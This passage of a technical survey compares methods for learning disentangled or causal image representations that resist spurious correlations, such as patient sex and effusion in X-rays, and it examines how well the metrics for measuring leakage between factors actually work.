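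z = Aᵀz + ε, which gives z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

The matrix A contains the strength of each causal arrow. If the only arrow runs from z₁ to z₂ with strength 0.8, then z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + ε₂. These latents have a correlation of 0.62 even when the noise variables are independent, each with variance 1. Another layer recomputes each latent from its causes, which lets people intervene. Setting z₁ to 2 moves the average of z₂ to 1.6, while setting z₂ leaves z₁ unchanged.

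With u for the labels of the factors, training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − D_KL(q(ε | x, u) ‖ p(ε)) − D_KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps the noise variables close to independent Gaussians, and the third keeps each latent close to its own label. Extra constraints forbid cycles in the graph and require A to predict each label from the labels of its causes. The graph therefore doesn't have to be known in advance, but every factor in it must be labelled.

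In the X-ray data, the last constraint would reward an arrow between sex and effusion because each label helps predict the other. The model cannot detect that this link comes from how researchers selected the patients.

Shen and colleagues designed DEAR to work with labels for only some of the images. Instead of learning the whole graph, it starts from a list of possible arrows, or at least an order in which causes come before effects. It then learns how strong each arrow is. The prior is

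z = f((I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ h(ε))

where f and h can distort each variable separately. Only the latents for the labelled factors follow this graph. Additional latents with an ordinary Gaussian prior represent everything else in the image.

Training compares two kinds of pairs: real images with their encoded latents, and latents drawn from the prior with the images generated from them. A discriminator learns to distinguish the two, and its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Training uses that estimate to update the encoder, the generator and the prior so that the two distributions move closer. The encoder's loss also includes λ times the error of its latents on the labelled images, with λ = 5 in all experiments.

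An encoder that minimizes DEAR's loss is provably disentangled if the networks are flexible enough and the causal prior can reproduce the true distribution of the factors. A hidden common cause can violate the second condition. The correct graph for sex and effusion has no arrow between them, so a DEAR prior with that graph would treat them as independent, and the loss would again favor mixing them. Adding a false arrow would let the prior match the correlation, but interventions along that arrow would then give wrong results.

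To test DEAR on spurious correlations, Shen and colleagues changed the training data so that the target label matched an irrelevant attribute in 80% of images, compared with about half of the test images. For CelebA, the target was a combination of six attributes, including youth and make-up, and the irrelevant attribute was an open mouth. For the pendulum, the target was whether the shadow was physically wrong, and the irrelevant attribute was the background colour. They then trained a classifier on each encoder's latents.

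| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Pendulum, worst group | Pendulum, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 59.1% | 82.1% | 60.5% | 87.4% |
| Plain classifier that also predicts the factors | 59.2% | 82.1% | 61.7% | 87.2% |
| Three labelled autoencoders with independent priors | 60.5–64.9% | 79.5–81.6% | 20.8–44.1% | 84.3–87.0% |
| DEAR, linear version | 76.1% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
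| The same with 10% of the factor labels | 71.4% | 81.0% | 74.1% | 92.6% |

DEAR raised worst-group accuracy by about 15 points or more on both data sets without lowering average accuracy. When DEAR was given only the causal order for CelebA, worst-group accuracy still reached 74.0%. The factor labels alone don't explain the gain, because the second classifier had them too. The causal prior may not fully explain it either, since DEAR also differs from the other autoencoders in its adversarial training. The CelebA task suits the method unusually well, because the six attributes that define the target are the ones DEAR learned to represent.

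### Replacing labels with an assumption about noise

Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, try to learn both the factors and the graph without labels. Their model, LANCA, assumes that each factor equals some function of its causes plus independent noise. The encoder turns an image into latents, and small networks predict each latent from its supposed causes. The differences between the latents and these predictions,

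ε̂ᵢ = zᵢ − fᵢ(causes of zᵢ)

are the residuals, which should be independent if the graph and the latents are right. The training loss is

L = L_recon + βL_indep + γ₁L_sparse + γ₂L_ent

L_recon measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image, both from the latents and from the latents regenerated by the causal equations. L_indep is the maximum mean discrepancy between the residuals and independent Gaussian noise. L_sparse penalizes arrows in the causal graph, and L_ent pushes the model toward a single causal order. The encoder is deterministic because the random draws in a variational autoencoder would add noise to the residuals. Training focuses on the causal order first and adds the arrow penalty later, because learning everything at once often produces an empty graph.

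Assuming additive noise rules out some distortions. Suppose s₂ = 2s₁ + n, where n is noise, and the latent for s₂ is s₂³. The effect of s₁ on that latent depends on n, so the noise is no longer additive. Ong and colleagues prove that if every latent depends on a single factor and the graph is correct, the latent for any factor with a cause must equal that factor up to scale and an added constant.

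But the paper also proves that the assumption doesn't rule out mixing. The latents s₁ and s₂ − 2s₁ are independent, so they satisfy the model with no arrows. They contain the same information as the true factors, and the penalty on arrows would be lower for them. The paper argues that training tends not to find such solutions in practice.

Their results only partly support this. In the next table, graph errors are missing, extra or reversed arrows, and the match is the average mutual information between each factor and its latent. Flow is a simulation of water running out of a container.

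| Model | Pendulum, graph errors | Pendulum, match | Flow, graph errors | Flow, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANCA | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.3 | 1.12 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 5.3 | 1.01 | 4.9 | 0.38 |
| CausalVAE with labels | 7.4 | 2.01 | 5.8 | 2.22 |

LANCA has the fewest graph errors, but the true pendulum graph has four arrows, so an empty graph would also have four errors. The labelled version of CausalVAE matched the factors about twice as well on both data sets, despite its poor graphs.

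A third data set, CANDLE, is closer to the problem of spurious correlation. It contains rendered objects in photographed scenes, where large objects can't appear in some rooms, so size and scene are correlated without either causing the other. LANCA scored 0.52 and CausalVAE without labels scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the latents of different factors overlap less. However, the researchers chose every model's settings using the same score, which requires knowing the true factors. They didn't test whether a classifier using LANCA's latents stays accurate when correlations shift.

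### Learning from pairs of images

Pairs of images that differ in only a few factors can replace labels with less demanding assumptions about the factors' causes. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give the example of two nearby video frames of a robot arm, in which some joints have moved and others haven't. Their method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't need to know which factors changed, or how many:

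1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussian distributions for each latent.
2. For each latent i, compute δᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δᵢ.
4. Treat every latent below the threshold as shared, and replace its two distributions with their average.
5. Decode both images and apply the usual β-VAE loss to each.

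Averaging forces the two images to have the same value for every shared latent, so the encoder must encode each change in the remaining latents. The earlier whitening example shows why this discourages mixing. With the latents (s₁ + s₂)/√3.6 and (s₁ − s₂)/√0.4, changing s₁ alone moves the second latent three times as far as the first. If the encoder is equally certain about both, δ is nine times as large for the second. The first latent's δ falls below the threshold, so the method averages that latent and the decoder can no longer reproduce the change exactly. If s₁ and s₂ had separate latents, only the latent for s₁ would change, and averaging the other would lose no information.

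The threshold can also miss a factor that changed. If two factors change and their latents have δ = 3 and δ = 1, while the others are near zero, the threshold is about 1.5 and the method treats the second factor as unchanged. The underlying theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the number of changed factors is fixed and known. It also assumes that the factors are independent.

Knowing exactly which factor changed can help, but incomplete information can make results worse. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), an older method that relies on this knowledge performed considerably worse when it was given the name of only one of several factors that had changed. Ada-GVAE avoids this risk by estimating the changes itself.

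Träuble and colleagues tested whether the method still works when the independence assumption is violated. They trained 360 models on Shapes3D images in which two factors were correlated, using pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor. If that factor was one of the correlated two, they drew its new value from those that usually accompany the other factor's value, so the pairs preserved the correlation and the change was often small. Many models still reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength, and the measure of unfairness fell sharply, sometimes to zero. Another 1,020 models, most of them trained on pairs sampled in other ways or on other images, showed the same trend.

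This is a strong result for rendered images, where a program can change one factor without changing the others. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this with a person's sex or race.

### Correcting a trained encoder

If an encoder has already mixed two factors, a few labels may be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues use labels for the two correlated factors to find the two latents that matter most for predicting them. They fit a linear regression from these latents to the factors, then replace the latents with the regression's predictions. The table shows the average entanglement score of object size and viewing angle over 180 Shapes3D models at each correlation strength.

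| Labelled images | Stronger correlation (σ = 0.2) | Weaker correlation (σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred labels. The correction brings the score close to the median for uncorrelated pairs in the same models, about 0.08, when the correlation is weaker, but not when it is stronger.

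Linear correction fails when the mixing involves more than two latents, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network can do better in these cases. Noise is probably also a problem, although these clean images don't test it. If the latents measure each factor imprecisely and the labelled images have the same correlation as the training set, the best regression uses evidence about one factor to predict the other, as in the noisy Gaussian example.

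### Separating the task from the camera view in robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. If the training data show some tasks only from the left and others only from the right, the robot may choose its task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, which aims to prevent this by combining pairs with a penalty on dependence.

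The method first trains two video encoders. The task encoder learns to give similar latents to videos of the same movement under different visual conditions, such as a new viewpoint, background or camera. The domain encoder learns to give similar latents to videos of different movements under the same conditions. Both use a contrastive loss, which rewards high similarity between the latents of a matching pair relative to their similarity to other videos in the batch. A further penalty pushes the combined latents towards independent Gaussians.

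The robot's model then learns to predict the task latent for the next few moments from the current image and instruction. It bases its actions on this prediction and on a representation of the present. Another penalty separates that representation from the domain latent. The two video encoders are needed only during training.

In a simulated test, the researchers swapped the views of the two groups of tasks. Success means completing the requested task, and the shortcut score measures how often the robot instead performed a task associated with the view.

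| Training method | Success | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicting ordinary future latents | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicting separated task latents | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows give the most informative comparison, because the models have the same architecture and additional training videos. Separating the latents therefore seems to matter more than predicting the future. On a physical robot, instruction following under swapped views rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that used the current task latent instead of the future one reached 83.3%, which also suggests that most of the improvement comes from separation.

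DILL depends on transformations that change the view but not the task. Kim and colleagues note that it doesn't address correlations with the layout of objects or the wording of instructions. They also warn that removing too much visual information can hurt performance when the background matters for the task.

### What people must know in advance

| Method | Labels or pairs | Other requirements |
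|---|---|---|
| Independent blocks | Labels for each block | Factors that are uncorrelated in the training data |
| Adversarial removal | Labels for the task and the non-causal factor | The same |
| Shuffling within labels | Discrete labels, some of which may be missing | Which correlation to ignore, and enough exceptions to it |
| CausalVAE | Labels for every factor in the graph | No hidden common causes |
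| DEAR | Factor labels for some images | A causal order or a list of possible arrows |
| LANCA | None for training, but true factors for choosing its settings | Additive noise, and training that avoids mixed solutions |
| Ada-GVAE | Pairs of related images | Only some factors differ within a pair |
| Correcting a trained encoder | About 100 labels for each of the two mixed factors | Mixing that is nearly linear and confined to two latents |
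| DILL | Pairs of transformed videos | Which visual changes leave the task unchanged |

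## How can one measure whether factors have leaked into each other?

None of these training methods guarantees separate factors, so people need to test the trained encoder. The most direct tests involve predicting one factor's label from the block meant for another, or measuring how accuracy changes as the correlation changes. Papers more often report summary scores, some of which can be high even when the encoder mixes correlated factors.

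### Predicting every label from every block

Müller and Berens predict both labels from both blocks, using test images in which the labels are uncorrelated. Their predictor takes a vote among the 30 images with the most similar latents. For chest X-rays, clean blocks would give this pattern:

| | Effusion block | Sex block |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting effusion | Well above 50% | About 50% |
| Predicting sex | About 50% | Well above 50% |

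Off-diagonal entries above 50% show leakage, since 50% is chance level for two equally common labels. The diagonal entries matter too, because an encoder that always returns the same numbers would score 50% off the diagonal. Such an encoder would also have low mutual information between blocks. In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, several methods achieved low mutual information but predicted the factors poorly, because they had discarded detail.

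Even a clean effusion block could predict sex with 95% accuracy on the training images, so effusion and sex must be uncorrelated in the test images. They should also be uncorrelated in the images used to fit the predictor. Suppose the effusion block contains the diagnosis and a faint trace of sex that gives the right answer for 70% of patients. A predictor fitted to the training set would guess sex from the diagnosis and ignore the weaker trace. It would score 50% on balanced images, and the test would miss the leak. A predictor fitted to balanced images would score 70%.

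The predictor must also be flexible enough to detect leaks that involve combinations of latents. If effusion e and sex s are each coded as +1 or −1, and the block contains e and e · s, then multiplying these two latents gives s, so the block completely determines sex. But neither latent alone correlates with sex in balanced data, so logistic regression gives both a weight of zero and misses the leak, which the nearest-neighbour vote would find.

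Coarse labels can cause a false alarm, as they can with conditional independence. If effusions tend to be larger in men, even a block that encodes only the effusion will predict sex better than chance.

### When balanced images are not available

Researchers who study models built around named concepts measure leaks in correlated data with the oracle impurity score. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) explains that the score compares how well one factor's latents predict another factor with how well the first factor's true labels predict it. In the X-ray training set, the true diagnosis predicts sex with 95% accuracy, so the diagnosis latents would suggest a leak only if they predicted sex with more than 95% accuracy. This comparison can miss leaks when a block of latents is noisy. For example, a block without a leak that gets the diagnosis right for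 90% of patients predicts sex with 86% accuracy, so a leak could raise this to 95% without being detected.

The related niche impurity score, from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), is meant to detect leakage spread over several latents. It seems less reliable, because in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) it tended to be lower for models with more leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) points out that neither score shows whether a model used the right part of the image, because both compare only predictions and labels.

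One can also test whether the effusion block still depends on sex among patients with the same diagnosis. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) runs such a test for every factor and block, holding all other factors fixed, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. The count does not measure the size of a leak, because with enough images the test detects even a negligible dependence on sex.

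### Reversing the correlation

The behavioural test measures how the finished classifier performs when the correlation between factors changes. Müller and Berens use three test sets: the collection's standard test images, a balanced selection, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images show combinations that were rare in training. They report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with effusion a higher score than a random patient without it. A classifier that used only sex would have an AUROC of 0.95 at the training correlation, 0.5 on balanced images and 0.05 on inverted ones. Funke and colleagues propose performance under a correlation shift as a measure of disentanglement because most other measures assume uncorrelated factors.

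For plain accuracy, one set of test images is enough if it includes every combination. Let m be the share of patients who fit the training pattern, here men with effusion and women without. If the images within each group stay the same and both diagnoses remain equally common, then

accuracy = m · (accuracy on patients who fit) + (1 − m) · (accuracy on exceptions)

If a model is 96% accurate on examples that follow the correlation and 60% accurate on the exceptions, its overall accuracy is 94% at the training correlation, 78% without a correlation and 62% when the correlation reverses. A reliable estimate of accuracy on the exceptions requires enough of them, since with only 50 the standard error would be about 7 percentage points.

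A classifier can pass this test even if the encoder leaks. Müller and Berens also used handwritten digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9 and line thickness as the non-causal factor. One method combined a maximum mean discrepancy penalty with extra copies of the rare combinations. Its digit block predicted thickness with 98% accuracy, yet the digit classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on inverted images and 0.98 on standard ones. The classifier had evidently learned to ignore thickness, but a new classifier fitted to the same block on correlated data might not. Conversely, a classifier that reads both blocks can fail when the correlation reverses, even if neither factor has leaked into the other's block.

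### How correlation distorts the standard scores

When the true factors are known, as in synthetic images, researchers often summarise the whole encoder in one number. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on recovering latent factors and found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. The MCC pairs each factor with a different latent and averages the absolute correlations of the best pairing:

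MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|

Here d is the number of factors and π is a pairing of factors with latents. A rank-based version also allows distortions such as e³. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both.

Now suppose both latents of an encoder equal s₁ + s₂, where the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Joshi and colleagues calculate that each factor's correlation with this sum is

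(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

The encoder scores 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.95 at a correlation of 0.8, and 0.32 at a correlation of −0.8. The score of 0.95 looks like near-perfect recovery, although the encoder cannot separate the two factors.

R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the latents explains, averaged over the factors. The next table gives both scores for four encoders.

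| Latents | MCC, ρ = 0 | MCC, ρ = 0.8 | R², ρ = 0 | R², ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum, twice | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The sum and the difference | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a linearly entangled encoder depends on the correlation between the factors, and state that it approaches 1 as that correlation approaches 1. The third row is an exception, because the difference between the factors becomes less correlated with each of them as their correlation rises. Correlation between factors can therefore raise or lower the MCC of an entangled encoder.

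Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. But R² measures whether the information is present, not whether it has leaked, so a linear mixture of the factors gets a perfect score. Correlation also inflates R² when the encoder has lost a factor, because the remaining latents partly predict it.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

The DCI scores come from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. A model predicts each factor from all the latents, and Rᵢⱼ records how important latent i is for predicting factor j. With K factors and L latents, the scores are

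Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ

Disentanglement, D, is 1 if a latent matters for only one factor, and completeness, C, is 1 if a factor needs only one latent. The overall D gives more weight to latents with more total importance. Informativeness, I, was originally the prediction error, but later work often uses 1 minus the error so that higher is better. With two factors, a latent whose importance splits 90% to 10% has a D of only 0.53. If one latent encodes the sum of the two factors and another encodes their difference, D and C are both 0, but informativeness is perfect.

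*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2022) adds a score for explicitness (E), which is 1 if the simplest predictor does as well as the most flexible one. If the simplest predictor is linear, perfect informativeness (I) and explicitness with low disentanglement (D) indicate linear entanglement.

Correlated test data can make clean latents look entangled. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose the latents are the two noisy observations x₁ and x₂, each of which depends on one factor. When the factors have a correlation of 0.8, the best regression for s₁ gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.81 and 0.14. With these weights as importances, D is 0.39. When the factors are uncorrelated, the second weight is zero and D is 1.

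A high average score can hide the mixing of a single pair of factors, as in the best-scoring Shapes3D model of Träuble and colleagues. The importance matrix R revealed the mixing in that model, so it is worth checking along with the score.

Joshi and colleagues found other ways to get a misleading score:

- An encoder that kept one of ten independent factors had perfect D, because lost factors carry no weight in the average. Only informativeness reveals the loss.
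- For a linear mixture, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten.
- Random latents reached an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples.

The last result probably comes from a very small sample, since the lower bound printed beside it matches 10 latents and 20 samples. The paper warns against the MCC whenever the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, but its formula, √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n samples, doesn't support a fixed ratio. With 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, the formula gives only 0.05. Scoring random latents of the same size is a safer check. The study built its encoders from formulas instead of training them, so it shows which failures are possible but not how common they are.

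### Scores based on interventions

The interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues measures how far a latent moves when its own factor stays fixed and the others change. For a latent z that should follow factor sᵢ,

IRS = 1 − Eₐ[max_b |E[z | do(sᵢ = a)] − E[z | do(sᵢ = a, others = b)]|] / max_s |E[z] − E[z | do(s)]|

The numerator is the shift caused by the worst change in the other factors for each value a, averaged over a. The denominator is the largest shift that any setting of all the factors can cause. If two factors range from −1 to 1 with mean 0, and z = s₁ + ks₂ for a positive k, the score is 1/(1 + k). For the plain sum (k = 1), the score is 0.5 however strongly the factors are correlated, because interventions remove the correlation.

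We can estimate the score without intervening, as long as the factors don't cause one another and the labeled data include every combination of them. To find the average latent under an intervention on effusion, we would average it separately for men and women with effusion, then weight the two averages equally, since half of all patients are men. A simple average over all patients with effusion would weight them 95 to 5. Rare combinations make the estimate noisy, and taking the maximum can exaggerate that noise.

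Suter and colleagues compared 50 latents from five models. One ranked in the top 18% by feature importance and the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% by robustness. It tracked an object's size closely, but changes in position or orientation could still change its value substantially.

Reddy and colleagues found that a barely trained model can have a high robustness score and still reconstruct images badly. They propose two other scores for confounded factors. Unconfoundedness checks whether different factors use different latents. If Z_I and Z_J are the sets of latents assigned to two factors,

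UC = 1 − average of |Z_I ∩ Z_J| / |Z_I ∪ Z_J|

over all pairs of factors and all images. If effusion used latents 1 and 2, and sex used 2 and 3, UC would be 0.67. The result depends on how many latents the researchers assign to each factor. For one model trained on dSprites, it was 0.90 with one latent per factor and 0.60 with two. UC also misses a weak leak inside a latent that the researchers assigned to only one factor.

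Counterfactual generativeness tests the decoder:

CG = average over factors of |effect of the factor's own latents − effect of all other latents|

To measure an effect, Reddy and colleagues replace the latents with very different values, generate a new image, and record how much a pretrained classifier's probability for the factor's original value changes. Ideally the effect is 1 for the factor's own latents and 0 for the others. Because CG is the absolute difference between the two effects, it would also be 1 if only the wrong latents mattered, so it is better to look at both effects. The score requires a decoder, which Müller and Berens's model doesn't have, and a classifier that doesn't itself rely on the spurious correlation.

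### An order of tests for a trained encoder

1. Set aside labelled images that the encoder has never seen, with enough examples of every combination of the label and the suspected factor. Split them into one part for fitting predictors and one for testing, and balance both.
2. Predict every label from every block with a flexible predictor. Repeat this with random latents of the same size to see what chance looks like.
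3. If the task block predicts the other factor, compare patients with similar severity, to rule out a false alarm from coarse labels.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy in each group, and calculate its accuracy with the original, absent and reversed correlation.
5. If the block leaks but accuracy is stable, keep that classifier and repeat step 4 for any new one. If the block looks clean but accuracy falls, check whether the classifier reads other blocks and whether some groups have harder images.
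6. If individual latents matter, for example for editing images, inspect the DCI importance matrix on balanced data and calculate the interventional robustness score.

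## Do separated encoders hold up in independent tests?

When researchers know which shortcut to remove and have labels for it, separating the encoder's blocks works well, but rebalancing the training data often gives nearly the same accuracy. Methods that try to recover causal factors without labels have done badly even on a simple physical system. These findings come from studies that run several methods on the same data, which is usually a harder test than the one in a method's original paper.

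### Ten ways to train on a 95% shortcut

Müller and Berens compared ten training procedures on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In each training set, 95% of the images fit a shortcut. Line thickness correlated with whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, and in the X-rays, patient sex correlated with effusion. In the retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the researchers created the shortcut with a filter that removes image detail of one particular size.

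The procedures, each tested with and without rebalancing, are plain training, adversarial removal and penalties based on three measures of dependence (distance correlation, the mutual information estimator MINE and maximum mean discrepancy). Rebalancing shows images with rare combinations of the two factors to the network more often, to weaken the link between the factors. To remove a 95% correlation, each rare image has to appear about 19 times as often as a common one.

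The table gives the AUROC on test images in which the correlation is reversed, averaged over five training runs. Chance is 0.5.

| Training procedure | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
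| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Plain training on the X-rays does slightly worse than chance. The best procedures also beat plain training on the collection's standard test images, scoring 0.88 against 0.79. The comparison is not fully independent, because Müller and Berens helped propose distance correlation for this purpose in earlier work.

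### Accuracy without a clean block

The ranking looks different when the task block has to predict the wrong factor. In the next table, 50% means no detectable leak.

| Training procedure | Digit block predicts thickness | Effusion block predicts sex | Drusen block predicts filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
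| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing comes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. However, its effusion block still leaks the patient's sex 67% of the time. On the digits, rebalancing raises the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.97 but does not reduce the leak.

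The classifier can be accurate despite the leak because it trains on rebalanced data, where sex no longer helps predict effusion, so it can learn weights that largely cancel the leak. These X-ray results therefore give a hospital little reason to add a penalty if it wants one effusion classifier and knows that sex is the shortcut. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of retraining the last layer comes from balanced data.

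A clean block would matter more if other people later fitted their own classifiers to it, which Müller and Berens did not test.

The retinal scans are the best evidence that separation can also improve the original classifier. Rebalancing alone averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs. Adding a distance correlation penalty raised the average to 0.98 and reduced the standard deviation to nearly zero, possibly because the penalty applies to every image. Rebalancing only repeats the same few exceptions, which a network can memorise while still using the shortcut for all the other images. The experiments don't test this explanation.

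Less leakage did not always mean better accuracy. Adversarial removal with rebalancing had a smaller leak on the X-rays (61%) than rebalancing alone, but a much lower AUROC. The three procedures with the cleanest blocks were all accurate, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the digits and retinal scans and at least 0.84 on the X-rays. Classifiers in this study could also be accurate without a clean block.

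### Why the penalty and rebalancing work together

The distance correlation penalty alone raises the X-ray classifier's AUROC only from 0.46 to 0.49, but the AUROC reaches 0.85 when the penalty is combined with rebalancing. This fits the earlier argument about forced independence, since clean blocks can satisfy the penalty only after rebalancing has removed the correlation in the data.

It is harder to explain why mutual information succeeds without rebalancing. On the balanced test images, the method's effusion block identifies effusion in 80% of cases and its sex block identifies sex in 90%. If clean blocks were equally accurate on the training images, their predictions would fit the pattern "men have effusion, women don't" for 72% of patients. Predictions from independent blocks would fit it for 50%. Training must therefore have stopped well short of full independence, perhaps because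 the estimator gives only a lower bound on the mutual information.

It was also by far the slowest method. On the X-rays it took 52 minutes to converge, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 2 for rebalancing alone. On the digits it took more than eight hours, while the other two took 3 minutes or less.

Müller and Berens then varied the strength of the training correlation. On the digits, no procedure was much better than plain training until more than 85% of the images fit the shortcut. At 98%, the best ones gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). On the retinal scans, improvements began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several procedures already helped at 70 to 85%. A mild correlation may therefore not justify any of these methods, but how strong it must be before they help depends on the images.

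A correlation of 95% or more is realistic. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source and the negative cases came from other hospitals. Networks trained on it used text markers and image borders as shortcuts. The benchmark is limited in comparison because it has only one known shortcut per data set. When several shortcuts are available, a network that can no longer use one may switch to another.

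### Removing patient attributes from medical images

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, are more pessimistic about encoders that remove sensitive attributes such as race. They first prove that removal cannot improve predictions when the model is used on the same kind of patients as in training. The proof assumes that a plain encoder, given enough data, keeps exactly the information that helps predict the diagnosis. There are then two cases:

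- If the plain encoder ignores the attribute, there is nothing to remove.
- If it keeps the attribute, the attribute must help predict the diagnosis in training. It will help equally in use, so removing it loses useful information.

Removing the attribute can therefore improve performance only if its link to the diagnosis changes, so a test on a random split of the original data should show no gain.

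They tested this with 660 training runs on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, which gave eleven combinations of data set and attribute. On unaltered data, adversarial removal matched plain training or did worse in all eleven. They then altered the training data for one group of patients in one of three ways and tested on unaltered data. They degraded the group's images, dropped some of its cases to raise or lower the disease's frequency, or corrupted its labels.

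Removal helped the affected group only when its images were degraded and the attribute was easy to read from an image. It helped little with the other two alterations. When the attribute was hard to read, removal made predictions substantially worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of the attribute and of the disease may be more tightly mixed in such images, so removing one damages the other.

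Dropping cases is the alteration most like the correlation between sex and effusion. In Müller and Berens's X-ray benchmark, adversarial removal did raise the AUROC, from 0.46 to 0.64. Plain training fails so badly at a correlation of 95% that even an imperfect method can improve on it, which may explain the difference between the studies. Both suggest that adversarial removal is a poor choice when better methods are available.

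Jones and colleagues also point out that any proper test of this kind needs one biased data set and one unbiased one, but people who have an unbiased data set could simply train on it.

### A real system with known factors

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested methods that are supposed to recover factors without being told their values, whereas the medical benchmarks supply labels for both factors. Their system is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers in between. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. The researchers set these themselves, so they know the true values for every image.

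The images contain enough information to predict the factors, since a small network trained on 5,000 labelled images did so on new images with an R² of 0.98 on one data set and 0.91 on another. For each method, Gamella and colleagues chose factor values that met its assumptions, then ran the method on real images and on images from a noise-free simulator.

| Method | Extra information it uses | Real images | Simulated images |
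|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A separate data set for an intervention on each factor | MCC of 0.285 | MCC of 0.891 |
| Multiview | Sensor readings that share some factors with the image | Recovers the colours but not the angles | Much the same |
| CITRIS | A time series with a record of every intervention | R² of 0.09 | R² of 0.12 |

The contrastive method was the only one that worked on simulated images. On real images, it failed to recover the factors and produced a very different causal graph in each of its five runs. Correlated factors can distort the MCC, but the factors in both sets of images came from the same causal model, so their correlation can't explain the lower MCC on real images.

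Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds noise whose relative strength depends on the polarizers. The contrastive method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. It also has to detect the effects of interventions in the latent space, and noise probably makes that much harder.

The multiview method recovers whatever two kinds of measurement have in common. It did reasonably well at finding the three colours from the image and a set of light sensors. It failed to find a polarizer's angle from the image and a sensor that reads the angle almost directly, although this looks like an easier task. The sensor encoder learned the angle, but the image encoder did not.

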